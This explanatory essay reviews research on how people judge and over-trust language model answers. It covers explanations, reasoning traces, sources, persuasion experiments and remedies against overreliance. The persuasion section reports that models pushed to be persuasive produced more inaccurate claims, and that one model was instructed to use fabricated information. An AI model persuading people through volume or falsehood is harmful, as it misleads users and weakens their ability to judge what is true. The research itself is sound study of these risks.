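In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by its token probabilities. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. They chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, 122 people read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

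The models' own confidence, taken from their probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates of people who read the models' explanations did so less well, at about 0.59 to 0.60, so little of the information about which answers were doubtful reached them. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

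A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and the confidence they expressed. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The barest versions, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the barest versions. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the barest versions (0.57).

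A model's tone can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which this confidence followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people problems to solve and a chatbot they could consult. Their three experiments included more than 1,300 people in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy was about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when its advice was correct, and 31% when its advice was wrong.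 Wrong advice lowered accuracy even when people were paid for correct answers.

Such advice can still be worth taking despite these figures. If the chatbot is right a share c of the time, average accuracy with it is 31 + 40c percent, which exceeds the 46% people scored alone once c is above 37.5%. People gained on average from a fairly unreliable adviser, but they did worse than they would have alone on the questions where it was wrong.

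In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and made people more confident. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this.

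Two experiments tested whether written reasoning helps people decide when to trust a model's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people yes-or-no questions on obscure facts, with answers from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, so that most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each of five groups of 25 people judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

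The last column below divides the share of right answers that people accepted by the share of wrong answers they accepted. As with a model grader, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio.

| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
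| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Palod and colleagues | Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Palod and colleagues | Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

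In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. The factors below 1 come partly from the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and on such questions the wrong answer tends to look more plausible.

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in their results, people who saw a full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two of them is at least 14 points. Only the traces and the one-sided case changed acceptance by about that much, and only for right answers.

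More worryingly, people in the same study rated the one-sided case the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they found a full reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. Feeling that they understood the reasoning went with more trust and, if anything, worse judgement.

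### Persuasion and accuracy

Helpful-sounding explanations are a mild form of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate persuasion by AI in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants held a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which. In three of the experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation.

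The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and they could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, they moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation to Save the Children by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

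Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up.

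In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues. They used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but also made some of the most persuasive ones less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. Choosing replies that a second model predicted would persuade also made some models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

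The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. For a given number of claims, a larger share of inaccurate ones didn't make a model more persuasive either. More likely, models under pressure to produce many facts produce more inaccurate ones, and listeners respond to the quantity.

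Most of the AI's effect on opinion also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the 2026 study's follow-up five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

### How much being convinced is worth

The factors in the table show roughly how much weight to give the feeling of being convinced. Suppose a model answers half of a certain kind of question correctly. A person like those in the Palod study, who reads a full reasoning trace and accepts the answer, should raise the probability that the answer is right from 50% to 58%. A pass from the hypothetical grader described earlier, with its factor of 4.75, would raise it from 50% to 83%.

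Persuasiveness isn't a reason to think an argument is false, either. With a factor near 1, a convincing answer from a model that is right 90% of the time on some kind of question is still about 90% likely to be right. The exception is a model that someone has instructed or trained to persuade, because the 2025 experiments found that this can make its claims less accurate. A reader who suspects this has a reason to check more of the premises, for example when a company's sales assistant recommends refinancing. The conclusion may still be true and might follow from the accurate claims alone.

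A reader convinced by their own check, such as multiplying out the brackets in f(40 + k²), has evidence that a reader who merely found the algebra impressive lacks. In the Palod study, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, and 47% of the time when they said they couldn't solve the problem.

### What the remedies achieve

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of having a model's answers include "I am not sure" when its internal confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. They did this by reanalyzing their second experiment, keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate,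 because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. The wording therefore helps when the person can look the answer up, ask someone else or leave the question alone.

Writing down an answer before reading the model's is worth the small effort, because it lets the reader see when the model has changed their mind and look for the premise that changed it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities in pictures, then answer again after seeing a model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain passages highlighted, or without a direct statement of the answer. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on it. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show what answering first does. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance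 During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who seldom accepted wrong advice tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the model's response, though careful people may simply have both habits.

**Asking why the advice might be wrong.** A cognitive forcing function is a design step that makes people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The most effective versions were often those people found most frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites contrary findings, in which such steps may have made people defer to the machine more, and notes that doctors grow tired of alerts.

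**Delays.** A forced delay is the simplest device of this type, but there is little evidence about its effect by itself. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, an AI that took about 92 seconds to reply was much less persuasive, but its messages were also much shorter, so the effect of the delay can't be separated from the effect of length. The result also doesn't show that people became better at noticing false claims. Asking a model for a short answer with its three most important premises is easier than waiting and leaves fewer claims to check.

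In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. No other remedy here has better evidence of improving both. But people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and sources made them more confident even when the answer was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the links. The experiment's sources were all real and relevant, which is often untrue of the citations in a model's answer, so a link that readers haven't opened should add little to their trust in the answer.

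**Opposing arguments.** In the Palod study, showing the case for and against an answer led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2% for the answer alone, but the 7-point difference is well within the margin of error. The opposing case may still turn up something to check, which was the earlier reason for asking for it.

People can also catch some errors without outside help. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers less often. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half.

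### Rejecting right answers

People also discard good advice. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues rejected about a third of its right answers. Some wrote that a one-sentence answer was hard to trust, or that missing links were a warning sign.

In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time. In those cases, people were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The models were right on about half of all the questions, so people did tend to disagree when the model was more likely to be wrong, but their own answers were right even less often. When people doubt a model's answer, checking it is therefore better than replacing it with a guess.

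Making people more sceptical can do harm if the model is usually right. In the Theta experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people got 47.7% of the questions right with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If the model had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted its right answers and its wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would have got 72.1% right with explanations and 69.2% with sources, compared with 90% if they had accepted every answer. Resolving to be more critical in general is therefore no substitute for keeping a record of the model's answers.

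### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. A wrong judgement cost people in the Palod study 25 cents, while a tenant could lose a deposit of 1,000. The effect of payment on "I don't know" answers suggests that higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but Shaw and Nave found that incentives didn't remove the harm done by wrong advice.

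Researchers also often choose participants who can't check the answer, to isolate the effect of the explanation. A mathematician reading a proof in her own field may do much better than these participants. But in the Steyvers study, people who rated their own expertise highly were no better at judging the models. Participants also usually couldn't use other tools, while a reader outside a study can run a program or open the lease.

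In nearly all the experiments, researchers observed people for less than an hour. Someone who uses a model every day may learn where it fails, or may stop checking after a long run of right answers. Half of the answers in the Kim and Palod experiments were wrong, so those experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when errors are rare. It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations with a persuasive model would accumulate, or fade as the effects of single conversations did.

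These studies used older models than many people now use. Steyvers and colleagues began with GPT-3.5, Theta's explanations came from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and the 2026 persuasion experiments used nothing newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to see. The tasks were also short, and none involved judging a ten-page proof.

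Readers can measure some of this themselves. They can add a column to their record of a model's answers and note, before checking each answer, whether it convinced them. Suppose the paralegal who checked 50 answers about court decisions found 30 of the 40 right answers convincing (75%) and seven of the ten wrong ones (70%). Right answers were then only 1.07 times as likely to be convincing as wrong ones, so finding an answer convincing was almost no evidence that it was right.
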